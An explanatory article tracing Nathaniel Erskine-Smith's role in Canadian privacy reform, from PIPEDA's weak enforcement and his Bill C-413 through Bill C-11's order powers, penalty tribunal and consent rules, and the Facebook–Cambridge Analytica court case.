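# Nathaniel Erskine-Smith on Canadian privacy reform, from Bill C-11 to Bill C-27

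## Canadian privacy law and Erskine-Smith's committee work before 2020

Nathaniel Erskine-Smith practised commercial litigation before he was elected to the House of Commons in 2015 as the Liberal member for Beaches—East York, a Toronto riding. He held the seat until 7 July 2026, served as housing minister from December 2024 to May 2025, and has sat on Toronto city council since November 2026. In the 2015–2019 Parliament, he was a vice-chair of the Commons committee that deals with privacy.

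Erskine-Smith spent much of that time trying to change the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament passed in 2000. Since 2020 the government has tried to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Consumer Privacy Protection Act, first in Bill C-11 and then in Bill C-27, but neither bill became law. Much of the argument over those bills concerns what the Privacy Commissioner, the independent officer of Parliament who investigates complaints under PIPEDA, can do to a company that breaks the rules.

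### How PIPEDA works

PIPEDA covers personal information that companies collect, use or disclose in the course of business. A province can substitute its own law if the federal government accepts it as substantially similar, as it has for Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, but the federal act still governs banks, airlines, telephone companies and data that crosses a border. Most of the act's substance is in a schedule of principles, which Parliament took from a 1996 national standard drafted by business, consumer, labour and government representatives.

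The core principle is consent. With some listed exceptions, a company needs a person's knowledge and consent before it collects, uses or discloses information about them. It must state its purposes in terms the person can reasonably understand, and it cannot refuse a service because someone won't consent to more than the service requires. Consent can be implied when the information is less sensitive, and people can withdraw it on reasonable notice, within legal and contractual limits.

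Enforcement is much softer than these rules suggest. The account here follows the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in *Towards Privacy by Design* (2018). Suppose a shopper learns that a retailer passed her purchase history to an advertiser without asking:

1. She files a complaint with the Privacy Commissioner.
2. The Commissioner investigates. He can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and compel the retailer to produce records, though he usually tries mediation and conciliation.
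3. If the complaint goes the distance, he writes a report, due within a year of the filing. Say he finds that the retailer broke the law and recommends that it stop.
4. The retailer can accept. It can also sign a compliance agreement, an option that Parliament added in 2015, and the Commissioner then stays out of court unless the retailer breaks its word.
5. Or the retailer can refuse, and the Commissioner cannot make it obey. For a binding order, either he or the shopper has to go to the Federal Court.

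The court hears the matter afresh rather than simply enforcing the report. It can award damages, but Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told MPs in 2017 that the awards had been very low. She thought they were unlikely to deter anyone except individuals struggling to defend their own privacy. Daniel Therrien, Commissioner until June 2022, pointed to the same gap when he told reporters in April 2018, "It's at the end, after the investigation, that our powers are lacking" (MobileSyrup, *Liberal MP introduces private member's bill to increase the privacy commissioner's powers*, 2018).

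### The committee's study and the Washington trip

The ethics committee began reviewing PIPEDA in February 2017. The act requires a parliamentary review every five years, but the last one had ended in 2007. Bob Zimmer, a Conservative, chaired the committee, with Charlie Angus of the New Democratic Party (NDP) and Erskine-Smith as vice-chairs. The committee heard 68 witnesses over 16 public meetings.

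The witnesses disagreed most clearly about whether the Commissioner should remain an ombudsman, who investigates and persuades, or become a regulator with the power to issue binding orders. Insurers, marketers, retailers and technology companies mostly wanted to keep the ombudsman or strictly limit any new powers. Krista Campbell, an official in the federal industry department, said a company may consult early about a new product with an office that can only advise, but may be warier of one that can also give it orders. Michael Karanicolas of the Centre for Law and Democracy, an advocacy group, doubted that the power was needed. He said companies already followed most of the Commissioner's recommendations, and binding orders would raise questions about the fairness of the office's investigations. But the power is meant for companies that refuse to comply, and a high rate of voluntary compliance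 is weak evidence about how to deal with them.

Therrien thought the power to make orders would "discipline the conversation" with companies. Chantal Bernier, a former acting Commissioner, supported fines where a company had been negligent. She argued that fines would make things fairer between companies that pay for good protection in advance and those that don't. She also thought that because companies profit from personal information, misusing it should cost them money.

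Four members of the committee took these questions to Washington from 2 to 4 October 2017. They attended a congressional hearing on the data breach at Equifax, the credit-reporting company, and met staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency that does most federal privacy enforcement. The FTC staff favoured stronger powers for the Canadian Commissioner, including orders and financial remedies, but Facebook's representatives did not.

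Erskine-Smith told the Commons about the Facebook meeting three years later, on 24 November 2020. According to his speech in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #35*, the officials said that "absolutely no new regulations were required in Canada" because PIPEDA was already a strong framework, and that new rules might affect the company's interest in investing there.

The ethics committee's account, published within five months of the trip, is milder. In it, the Facebook representatives called PIPEDA's collaborative approach effective and said that order-making powers would change the relationship between companies and the Commissioner's office. They warned that audits and orders can generate costs, and suggested that companies see the Canadian approach as a positive factor when deciding where to invest. The two accounts are compatible, since praising light regulation for attracting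 investment can easily sound like warning against heavier regulation. But the claim that Canada needed no new rules at all comes only from Erskine-Smith's recollection, and he said he was unsure which colleague had asked the question.

Facebook's record also made it an awkward advocate for the collaborative approach. In 2011 it had agreed to settle FTC charges that it deceived users about what it kept private, and the settlement required periodic outside audits of its privacy practices for 20 years.

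### The 2018 report and the government's reply

The committee made 19 recommendations in February 2018. The Government of Canada replied that June in a letter from Navdeep Bains, the minister responsible for industry. On the subjects that later came up in Bill C-11, the two documents compare as follows.

| Subject | Committee's recommendation | Government's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Keep it as the core of the law. Make explicit opt-in the default for secondary uses of data, with a view to opt-in for every use | Agreed that consent should stay at the core; wanted further examination of ways to strengthen it |
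| Algorithmic transparency (openness about how automated systems work) | Consider measures to improve it | Saw promise in the idea; would consult |
| Data portability (a person's right to move their data between companies) | Amend PIPEDA to create the right | Saw promise in the idea; would consult |
| Orders and fines | Amend PIPEDA so that the Commissioner can make orders and impose fines | Would study the full range of options |
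| Audits and complaints | Give the Commissioner broad audit powers and a choice of which complaints to investigate | Would study the full range of options |

The committee supported keeping consent requirements despite considerable testimony that consent no longer works. Vincent Gautrais, a law professor at the University of Montréal, said that companies used it to protect themselves by burying their methods in pages of terms. Several witnesses proposed relying on implied consent wherever the risk of harm was low. Scassa objected that nobody can judge the risk when data is collected, because it depends on what someone else later combines the data with. The committee reasoned that personal autonomy requires people to be generally free to decide what happens to their information, so it asked for more explicit consent.

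The committee called for the act to be amended on portability and the Commissioner's powers, but it asked the government only to "consider" acting on algorithms. Erskine-Smith's 2020 summary, "we recommended algorithmic transparency", slightly overstates the recommendation on algorithms.

Bains accepted that the privacy regime had to change and that it was time to look closely at enforcement, but he did not commit to any new power for the Commissioner. He wrote that any new model had to take account of fundamental justice, the overall mandate of the Commissioner's office and the risk to open dialogue between that office and business, which Campbell had raised the year before. He was also cautious about copying the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect in May 2018. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it does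 not consider adequate, and Canada wanted to keep the adequacy status it had held since 2001. The government believed Canada could do so without necessarily matching every right in the GDPR.

### Bill C-413

The government's reply became available on 19 June 2018, according to the law firm Carters in *Government Signals Changes to PIPEDA Needed* (2018). Although his own government had just promised more study, Erskine-Smith proposed statutory text the next day in Bill C-413, a private member's bill (one introduced by an MP who is not a minister). The bill can hardly have been a response to the government's letter, since bills take longer than a day to draft.

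In a speech of about a minute, he presented the bill as a way to carry out the committee's unanimous recommendations on enforcement. The House of Commons of Canada's *Commons Debates* (2018) records him saying, "What we have is an ombudsman. What we need is a regulator." He also said that companies that profit from personal information "should suffer a financial loss when they misuse our personal information", which is very close to what Bernier had told the committee.

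The text that the House of Commons of Canada published as *Bill C-413* (2018) is short and leaves the consent rules alone. It would have made four main changes:

- **Compliance orders.** After an investigation, the Commissioner could order a company to do, or stop doing, anything reasonable and necessary to bring it into line with the act. Once the Commissioner filed a certified copy with the Federal Court, the order would have the force of a court order.
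- **Audits.** The Commissioner could audit a company to verify compliance or prevent a breach. Under PIPEDA he first needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company is breaking the rules.
- **Choice of complaints.** The Commissioner could decline or drop a complaint where an investigation was "not necessary or reasonably practicable". A complainant could still take the matter to court.
- **Fines.** A company that knowingly or recklessly broke the act's central obligations would commit an offence, with a maximum fine of C$15 million on summary conviction (the simpler procedure) or C$30 million on indictment. The court would weigh the company's size, its record, its cooperation, the sensitivity of the data and the harm done.

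Bill C-413 did not go as far on fines as the committee had recommended. The committee wanted the Commissioner to impose them, but the bill required a prosecution, a conviction and proof that the company had acted knowingly or recklessly. A merely careless company would have faced an order but no fine. Some coverage missed this, including the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Bill would give OPC more regulatory powers*, which stated that the Commissioner's office could fine companies up to C$30 million.

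The cap was also a flat sum, although Bernier and others had recommended a percentage of revenue. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €400 million. A C$30 million fine would do little to deter a company that size.

The bill gave companies no right to appeal an order, which would have left them with ordinary judicial review. It also would have required the Commissioner to write a report only when he decided *not* to make an order. Since a complainant normally needs that report before applying to the Federal Court, the shopper in the earlier example might have won her order but been unable to claim damages. This looks like an oversight of the kind that detailed committee study is meant to catch.

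C-413 never reached second reading, the debate in principle. The Parliament of Canada's *C-413* (2018) page lists that stage as "not reached" and gives first reading, on 20 June 2018, as the bill's latest activity. A lottery decides which private members' bills the House will debate, and C-413 had not come up when the Parliament ended in September 2019. The House had voted on an earlier proposal for order-making power, Bill C-475 from the NDP's Charmaine Borg, and defeated it in January 2014. The Commissioner's office told MobileSyrup that it welcomed C-413. Frank Baylis, another Liberal on the committee, joined Erskine-Smith at the press conference, which CPAC broadcast as *Liberal MP Tables Bill to Give Privacy Commissioner More Powers* (2018).

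### The International Grand Committee

After the February 2018 report, the committee investigated Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through a third-party app. That inquiry led its members to work with legislators abroad. In his 2020 speech, Erskine-Smith said that he and his colleagues "helped found" the International Grand Committee, a joint body of parliamentarians from more than ten countries, and hosted its second meeting, in Ottawa, on big data, privacy and democracy. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not appear before it, although he had said he would like to work with parliamentarians.

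Erskine-Smith shared the credit for this with Zimmer, Angus, the Conservative Peter Kent and the Liberal Raj Saini. Asked about the committee's work later in the same debate, recorded on openparliament.ca, he said that nobody watching could have told which party's member was questioning the officials from Facebook and Google. Angus, an opposition MP, said he felt he should have co-written parts of Erskine-Smith's speech.

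### The government's bills

The speech was in support of the first of three government bills:

- **Bill C-11**, November 2020 to August 2021. It lapsed when Parliament dissolved for an election.
- **Bill C-27**, June 2022 to January 2025. It lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ends a session and the unfinished government bills in it.
- **Bill C-36**, introduced in June 2026, a few weeks before Erskine-Smith gave up his seat.

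## The Commissioner's powers and penalties under Bill C-11

Navdeep Bains, the minister who had promised in 2018 to study enforcement, introduced Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020. Its Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have given the Privacy Commissioner the power to issue binding orders. The ethics committee had wanted the Commissioner to impose fines as well, but C-11 left fines to a new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal and, for offences, to the courts.

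### From complaint to court

Under C-11, the shopper's complaint that her retailer passed her purchase history to an advertiser could have led to much more than a recommendation. The section numbers below refer to the proposed CPPA, as printed in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-11* (2020).

1. **Complaint.** The shopper files a complaint (section 82). The Commissioner can also start one himself if he has reasonable grounds.
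2. **Investigation.** The Commissioner normally has to investigate (section 83). He can try mediation or conciliation (section 84), or sign a compliance agreement with the retailer (section 86), which rules out an inquiry unless the retailer breaks it.
3. **Inquiry.** If the complaint is still unresolved, he may open an inquiry, a stage that PIPEDA does not have (section 88). Both sides have a right to be heard and to bring a lawyer (section 90). He has a year from the filing of the complaint to finish, and can give himself up to one more (section 92).
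4. **Binding order.** If he finds that the retailer broke the law, he can order it to stop, to take steps to comply, or to publish what it is doing to correct its practices (section 92).
5. **Recommendation of a penalty.** If the retailer broke one of a short list of provisions, he must also decide whether to recommend a penalty (section 93). He considers the nature of the breach, the retailer's record and any compensation it has paid voluntarily.
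6. **Tribunal.** Either side has 30 days to appeal (section 100), and the tribunal can substitute its own decision for the Commissioner's (section 102). It also decides whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be. It cannot impose one if the retailer proves that it took due care to prevent the breach (section 94).
7. **Court.** The tribunal's decision is final, except that the losing side can ask the Federal Court for judicial review (section 21 of the separate act creating the tribunal).

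An order that is upheld in this process, or that nobody appeals, can be enforced as a court order once the Federal Court receives a certified copy (sections 103 to 105). The shopper could then sue for damages if the finding against the retailer was final (section 106).

Whether the retailer risked a penalty would depend on how it broke the law. Section 93's list of violations that can lead to a penalty includes disclosing information for a new purpose without valid consent, so a retailer that had never mentioned advertisers could face a penalty. But the list omits most of section 15, the main consent provision. A retailer that relied on an uninformative notice, or wrongly treated her consent as implied, would receive an order but no penalty. It would risk a fine only if it knowingly disobeyed the order and a prosecutor took it to court (section 125).

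### What Erskine-Smith welcomed

At second reading on 24 November 2020, Erskine-Smith said that Canada needed strong privacy and digital rights "and a strong regulator to enforce them", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. To him, this meant one that could make orders, carry out audits and levy fines, and he said the bill provided all three powers. He called it a serious and long overdue reform that deserved support in principle, and he expected to improve it in committee.

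He was right about the orders, but the audit power was barely an improvement on PIPEDA. Section 96 kept PIPEDA's condition that the Commissioner have reasonable grounds to believe there had been a breach before starting an audit. Six days after the speech, Thompson and Snider pointed this out in *CPPA* (2020), a guide for clients of the law firm Dentons. Erskine-Smith's own bill of June 2018 would have removed that condition. An audit under C-11 would also have led to recommendations, not an order (section 97).

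In a submission on the bill to the ethics committee on 11 May 2021, Commissioner Therrien asked Parliament to drop the condition that he have grounds to believe a breach had occurred before conducting an audit (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021). He reasoned that people rarely complain about practices they don't know about, so a regulator that waits for evidence will miss many breaches. He noted that Alberta, Quebec, the United Kingdom and Australia already allowed audits or similar checks without such grounds.

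### How large the penalties could be

Erskine-Smith told the House that the tribunal could levy "$10 million to a maximum of $25 million for more serious fines". Both figures appear in the bill, but he left out the alternative limits based on global revenue. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *House of Commons Debates* (2020), Bains had given both caps in full in his opening speech that morning: the higher of C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, and the higher of C$25 million or 5%.

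A court, not the tribunal, would have imposed the larger fine after a prosecution, as Charland, Savoie and van den Berg explain in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-11* (2020), written for the Library of Parliament. The fine would have applied to companies that obstructed the Commissioner, knowingly disobeyed an order or knowingly broke certain provisions, such as the duty to report serious data breaches. Thompson and Snider also mistakenly attributed these fines to the tribunal. PIPEDA's maximum fine was C$100,000, far below either cap.

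If *R* is a company's gross global revenue in the previous financial year, the two maximums are:

- tribunal penalty: the higher of C$10 million and 0.03 × *R*
- court fine on indictment: the higher of C$25 million and 0.05 × *R*

For two companies of different sizes, they work out as follows.

| | Revenue of C$100 million | Revenue of C$2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% of revenue | C$3 million | C$60 million |
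| **Maximum tribunal penalty** | **C$10 million** | **C$60 million** |
| 5% of revenue | C$5 million | C$100 million |
| **Maximum court fine** | **C$25 million** | **C$100 million** |

The percentage cap exceeds the fixed cap once revenue passes about C$333 million for the tribunal's penalty (10 ÷ 0.03) and C$500 million for the court's fine (25 ÷ 0.05). Erskine-Smith's figures are correct for the smaller company, but for the larger one they understate the maximum penalty by a factor of six and the maximum fine by a factor of four. He made the bill sound weaker to the House than it was, since the percentages make the caps matter to a company the size of Facebook, and his own 2018 bill had nothing like them.

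These are maximums, and the tribunal would have had to consider what a company could afford (section 94). Therrien objected to how few kinds of breach could lead to a penalty. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada compared the bill with laws in the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, California, Ontario and Quebec, and found no other list of breaches as narrow as the one in section 93. The list omitted the rules on the form and validity of consent, the many exceptions to consent, and companies' duty to account for how they handle data. Therrien thought this made the penalties "completely ineffective".

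That is too strong, because the list did cover consent obtained by deception, poor security and the failure to report a breach. But much of a privacy regulator's work involves companies that stretch the meaning of consent, and the penalties in the table mostly would not have applied to them. Erskine-Smith spent a good part of his speech on the weakness of consent under PIPEDA but did not mention this gap.

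### The case against the tribunal

Bains defended the tribunal as a safeguard of procedural fairness and a less formal way to appeal. According to another speech for the government, in openparliament.ca's *C 11*, the government wanted someone other than the Commissioner to impose penalties because companies had said during consultations that penalties could seriously damage them or even put smaller firms out of business.

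Brian Masse, the New Democrat who spoke immediately before Erskine-Smith, thought the design would weaken the Commissioner. His objections, as recorded by openparliament.ca, were these:

- **Delay.** A case could go from the Commissioner to the tribunal and then to court, and take so many years that the result no longer mattered. He pointed to the slow decisions of the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator.
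- **Political appointments.** Masse accepted that most government appointees were good people, but thought that the process was open to political meddling and outside influence. Only one member would need experience in privacy law.
- **Power to overturn the Commissioner.** He wanted members with more judicial experience and no power to reverse the Commissioner's decisions.

Masse also worried that if penalties came late or lacked credibility, careless firms could undercut competitors that had paid to protect their customers' data. Chantal Bernier had made much the same argument for fines in 2017.

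The bill supports Masse's point about appointments. According to Charland and colleagues, cabinet would choose three to six members on the minister's recommendation, for renewable terms of up to five years. Cabinet could remove members only for cause, which gives them some protection, but those hoping for a second term would still depend on the government. Masse was also right that the tribunal could overturn the Commissioner's decisions, though this power had limits. The tribunal could correct any error of law, but it could disturb findings of fact only for a "palpable and overriding error", meaning an obvious mistake that affected the result. It could also be tougher than the Commissioner, because a complainant could appeal his decision not to recommend a penalty.

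Therrien made a fuller case six months later. By then the bill had stalled at second reading, where it was last debated on 19 April 2021, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-11, 43rd Parliament, 2nd session* (2020) page. Therrien argued that the Federal Court already protected companies from unfair treatment, and that no other jurisdiction put a tribunal between its privacy regulator and the courts. He added that a court had found his office in breach of natural justice only once in almost 40 years.

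The office's clean record doesn't show how it would handle penalties of C$60 million. Its findings under PIPEDA were not binding, and Thompson and Snider observed that companies could not appeal them and had little chance of success on judicial review.

Therrien's argument about settlements is stronger. When a regulator can impose a fine itself, a company that expects one has a reason to negotiate. Under C-11, the Commissioner's only leverage would have been the power to recommend a fine, and the bill did not allow a compliance agreement once an inquiry had begun, so companies would have had good reason to keep fighting.

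The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also estimated how long a contested complaint would take:

| Route | Estimated time |
| --- | --- |
| C-11, breach not on the penalty list, ending in a court fine | 7.5 years |
| C-11, breach on the list, ending in a tribunal penalty | 5 years |
| Commissioner imposes the penalty, with judicial review | 3.5 years |
| Negotiated agreement that includes a penalty | 2 years |

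These estimates come from an office that wanted the fining power for itself, and the three longer ones assume that the company fights at every stage. The tribunal accounts for a year and a half of the delay. The short list adds another two and a half years, because a company can be fined for an unlisted breach only after it has disobeyed an order and a criminal case has concluded. By these estimates, a longer list would have saved more time in the slowest cases than abolishing the tribunal.

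### The comparison with competition law

Erskine-Smith, who had heard Masse's speech or at least its themes, said he understood some of the caution about the tribunal. But he said the design was "consistent with the competition commissioner and tribunal operations" and deserved a more serious look. He also called it "a no-brainer" that the tribunal's members should have more privacy expertise. His defence was fairly mild and did not address the delay.

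For penalties, the Privacy Commissioner's role under C-11 would have been comparable to that of the Commissioner of Competition, who investigates and then applies to the Competition Tribunal for a decision. The Privacy Commissioner would have investigated and then recommended a penalty to a tribunal, which would have made the decision. Therrien's submission describes the Competition Tribunal as the closest procedural match among the federal tribunals it considered.

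The comparison with the Competition Tribunal works much less well for orders. That tribunal is the first body to rule on cases brought by the Commissioner of Competition, whereas the privacy tribunal would have heard appeals after the Privacy Commissioner had already held an inquiry, heard both sides and issued a reasoned decision. Masse and Therrien objected to this extra round of argument before anyone could reach a court.

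The two tribunals would also have differed in their membership and in where their decisions could be challenged. The Competition Tribunal has up to six Federal Court judges and up to eight lay members, and challenges to its decisions go directly to the Federal Court of Appeal. C-11 did not require any judges on its tribunal and sent challenges to the Federal Court, one level lower. Therrien wanted no tribunal, but if Parliament insisted on one, he asked for a majority of sitting or retired judges, lay members who collectively had privacy experience, and a direct route to the Federal Court of Appeal. These changes would have made it more like the Competition Tribunal, to which Erskine-Smith had compared it.

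Erskine-Smith's proposal would have met part of Masse's objection to the tribunal's membership, but it would not have addressed the extra layer or the lack of judges. The bill also left unclear whether the Commissioner could appear at the tribunal to defend his own orders, and the proposal would not have settled this. If he could not appear, the shopper might have had to face the retailer's lawyers alone.

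### Small companies

After the speech, Damien Kurek, a Conservative from rural Alberta, asked about smaller businesses, which he said lack the lawyers and departments that large companies have to deal with privacy law. Erskine-Smith replied that proportionality was really important and that the committee should look at the concern. But he cautioned that some small companies "collect mountains of personal information", and that what a company does should worry legislators more than its size.

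This position is sensible, since a firm with ten employees can hold health or location data on millions of people. The bill already partly reflected it, as section 108 required the Commissioner to consider the volume and sensitivity of the information a company held, as well as its size and revenue.

The penalty caps fit his principle less well. Each cap has a dollar minimum, so the maximum penalty is largest, relative to revenue, for the smallest firms. The C$10 million maximum is 10% of annual revenue for the smaller company in the example above, and 200% for a business that takes in C$5 million. Such a business would have had to rely on the tribunal's duty to consider its ability to pay.

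Therrien agreed with the aim of section 108 but not with making it mandatory. He expected companies to claim in court that he had given too little weight to their size, which would delay his investigations. He proposed that the act merely encourage the Commissioner to consider size and the other factors, or move them into its statement of purpose.

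## Consent and privacy as a human right in the Bill C-11 speech

Erskine-Smith opened his speech on Bill C-11 by calling privacy a human right that is "inextricably connected to our personal autonomy", according to openparliament.ca. He then read from two European texts to support this view. Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, aims to protect people when others process their data and so to uphold their human rights, "in particular the right to privacy". The GDPR similarly protects people's "fundamental rights and freedoms". Canada had not joined the convention and the GDPR is EU law, so Parliament did not have to write its own law the same way.

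Brian Masse had also linked digital rights to human rights a few minutes earlier, but he included internet speeds, affordability and cyberbullying. Erskine-Smith's claim was narrower. He tied privacy to autonomy, which was the reason the ethics committee had given in 2018 for keeping consent at the core of the law.

### The purpose clause

C-11 stated its purpose more cautiously in section 5 of the proposed CPPA. As printed by the House of Commons of Canada, the section recognised both "the right of privacy of individuals" and "the need of organizations" to handle personal information for purposes that reasonable people would find appropriate, but it did not call privacy a human or fundamental right. Most of the wording came from PIPEDA, and the main addition was a passage about cross-border data flows and the economic activity that relies on them.

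Commissioner Therrien objected when the government tabled the bill. In a statement that Charland and colleagues quote, he said the clause "gives equal weight to privacy and the commercial interests of organizations". He added that the bill allowed new commercial uses of personal information without consent but did not make them conditional on respect for privacy rights.

That second complaint is too strong. Section 12 limited every collection, use or disclosure to appropriate purposes, whether or not the company needed consent. The factors for judging a purpose were how sensitive the information was, whether the company had a legitimate business need, how well the practice met that need, whether a less intrusive method would work at a comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits. But several of these factors are based on the company's needs, and none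 treats privacy as a right that should normally prevail. The purpose clause could have affected close cases because section 108 required the Commissioner to take the act's purpose into account.

Erskine-Smith did not mention the clause, even when he listed fixes. This is surprising, since he had just read out two purpose clauses that put individual rights first. The government did not offer to recognise a fundamental right to privacy until 2023, in its amendments to Bill C-27.

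### The Cambridge Analytica exchange

Erskine-Smith used an example from the committee's Cambridge Analytica inquiry to show how weak consent was in practice. The data had come from thisisyourdigitallife, a Facebook app that collected information about its users and their friends. He recalled that under 300 Canadians had used the app but thousands had their information shared. When he asked Facebook's officials how thousands of people could have given meaningful consent, he told the House, a representative answered "with a straight face somehow" that it was in the terms and conditions.

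His first figure was right, but "thousands" was far too low. CIPPIC (2026), a University of Ottawa law clinic that later intervened in the court case, puts the number of Canadian installations at 272. It cites Facebook's estimate that the data of more than 600,000 Canadians may have been disclosed, about 2,200 for each installation. The estimate covers possible disclosures, so it doesn't show how many Canadians' data reached Cambridge Analytica. Still, it makes his question harder for Facebook to answer, because almost none of these people had installed the app.

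Therrien reached the same view of consent in his April 2019 findings. According to CIPPIC, he found that Facebook had failed to obtain valid, meaningful consent and to safeguard users' information. He could not order Facebook to do anything, so in 2020 he took the company to the Federal Court.

### The case against Facebook

Justice Manson of the Federal Court dismissed the case in 2023. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's summary, he found that the Commissioner had not shown that Facebook failed to obtain meaningful consent or to protect the data adequately.

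The Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 9 September 2024. According to heise online's *Facebook's data transfer to Cambridge Analytica was wrong in Canada after all*, it held that "no user provided meaningful consent to all data disclosures" in the relevant period because Facebook's terms were too long and vague. EverythingGP's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear Facebook privacy case* (2025) reported that the court also found that Facebook had invited millions of apps onto its platform without supervising them adequately, and that the lower court had erred in law by not engaging with the evidence on this point. Facebook did not have to pay a fine.

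This is the latest ruling on whether Facebook broke the law, but it is on hold. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* shows that the Court of Appeal stayed its own order in December 2024 and that the Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal on 12 June 2025. All nine judges heard the case on 19 March 2026 and had not ruled by late October.

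*Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, explains that the Supreme Court has to decide what meaningful consent requires and how closely a company must monitor the third parties it gives data to. Swift (2026) reported in *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court* that the judges often put Facebook's lawyer on the defensive over consent, though questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result.

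Erskine-Smith argued in 2020 that under stronger consent rules no Facebook representative could have given that answer with a straight face. If the Court of Appeal's ruling stands, PIPEDA's existing standard was strong enough to reject that answer. The larger problem would then be enforcement, since Facebook is still under no enforceable order eight years after the original complaint. But two courts applying the same standard reached opposite conclusions, which supports his case for clearer rules.

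### The phone and the app

Erskine-Smith then compared buying a phone with downloading an app. He said he doesn't have to read the terms and conditions when he buys a phone, because consumer protection law adds implied warranties to the sale, such as a promise that the goods are of reasonable quality. When he downloads an app onto the same phone, he has to read the terms to protect himself. He called this untenable because nobody can read the contract for every app.

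Erskine-Smith proposed asking people for consent less often but more clearly. A company would not need explicit consent for uses a consumer would reasonably expect. For any secondary use beyond that, it would need "explicit opt-in consent" and would have to make very clear how, if at all, it would use the information.

Just before setting out this rule, he said that "we ought to be more wary of privacy by default". He almost certainly meant that Parliament should pay it more attention, though "wary" literally implies a warning against it. Privacy by default usually means that a person who changes no settings shares only what the service needs. His next sentence said that legislators should be "more concerned about" privacy by default, and his opt-in rule would create such a default, because a customer who did nothing would have agreed to no secondary uses.

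Erskine-Smith's comparison with warranties supports stronger protection than the opt-in consent he asked for. An implied warranty protects even a buyer who has read nothing, while opt-in consent still depends on people reading and understanding a request. A restaurant customer may well tap "agree" just to see the menu. C-11's closest equivalents to a warranty were the limits that applied regardless of consent, such as the appropriate purposes test in section 12. PIPEDA has a similar limit, so an app user who skips the terms is not quite as unprotected as he implied.

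An opt-in does have one advantage over a fixed rule in letting people decide whether to trade their data for a discount. Nearly everyone wants a phone that works, but people differ over that trade.

### C-11's consent rules

Erskine-Smith told the House that C-11 contained the stronger consent rules his committee had recommended. In two respects it did. Companies would have needed express consent unless they could establish that implied consent was appropriate, given the person's reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of the information. They would also have had to tell people the following in plain language (section 15):

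- the purposes for which they wanted the information
- how they would collect, use or disclose it
- the reasonably foreseeable consequences
- the specific type of information involved
- the names or types of any third parties that might receive it

But the bill dropped an important test. As Charland and colleagues point out, consent under PIPEDA is valid only if it is reasonable to expect the person to understand what they are agreeing to. A company could have supplied all the information on C-11's list without meeting that standard, although the plain-language requirement would have helped people understand it.

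Facebook might have listed "apps your friends use" as a type of third party and argued that this was enough. It would have had more trouble with the requirement for express consent, since few people expect a friend's app to collect their data.

A delivery app might use a customer's address to bring her dinner and then sell the address to a data broker. The table compares Erskine-Smith's rule with C-11 for this example and for some other things the app might do.

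| What the app does | Erskine-Smith's rule | Bill C-11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the address to deliver her order | No explicit consent | No consent (section 18) |
| Gives the address to an outside courier | No explicit consent | No consent (section 19) |
| Uses her orders to target advertising at her | Opt-in, unless she would reasonably expect it | Consent, which could be implied in some cases (sections 15 and 18) |
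| Removes identifying details and studies her orders to develop a new product | Opt-in, unless she would reasonably expect it | No consent (sections 20 and 21) |
| **Sells the address to a data broker** | **Opt-in** | **Consent, almost certainly express (sections 14 and 15)** |

Section 18, the bill's new exception for business activities, let a company collect or use information without a person's knowledge or consent for certain activities, including delivering something the person had asked for. The exception applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use, and if its purpose was not to influence the person's behaviour or decisions. The first condition is very close to Erskine-Smith's test. Bains defended the exception on similar grounds, according to the House of Commons of Canada, arguing that consent would mean more if companies stopped asking for it in lengthy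 agreements that nobody reads.

Bains illustrated the business activities exception with a shop that passes a customer's address to a delivery company, but the exception did not cover disclosure, as the law firm Miller Thomson noted. The shop would instead have relied on section 19, which allowed transfers to service providers. Section 11 required the shop to make sure that the courier protected the address to substantially the same standard, and the courier would have taken on the act's full obligations if it used the address for anything else.

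None of these exceptions would have covered the sale. A broker that buys addresses for its own purposes is not providing a service to the app. Another exception, for mergers and similar deals, excluded transactions whose main purpose was to buy or sell personal information (section 22). The app also could not have made consent to the sale a condition of delivering dinner. So the bill and Erskine-Smith's rule would have led to much the same result in the case that worried him most, although C-11 did not specify whether the app had to request consent to the sale separately.

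They differ more over uses that a customer would never think of. The bill let companies use de-identified data for internal research without the customer's knowledge, and give such data to hospitals, universities and other public bodies for "socially beneficial" purposes (section 39). The business activities listed in section 18 included those where consent was impracticable because the company had no direct relationship with the person, a description that fits data brokers. The section's two conditions would have ruled out many of a broker's uses, including targeted advertising, but the lack of a relationship is an odd reason to excuse a company from asking for consent. Erskine-Smith did not discuss these exceptions, though he said Parliament should think more deeply about the consent rules. C-27 later added an exception for a company's legitimate interests.

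### Children and the right to be forgotten

Erskine-Smith wanted the consent rules to address children in particular, who "live their entire lives online", but he proposed no specific rule. C-11 had little on the subject. Section 4 would have let a parent or other authorised person exercise a minor's rights, a provision that PIPEDA lacks. The bill did not set an age at which children could consent for themselves or specify which uses of their data were prohibited.

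The Commissioner's office has since tried to fill some of this gap with a Children's Privacy Code, released on 20 October 2026. The code recognises that children become more capable of making their own decisions as they mature. Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) stresses that the code is guidance on how PIPEDA applies and creates no new legal obligations.

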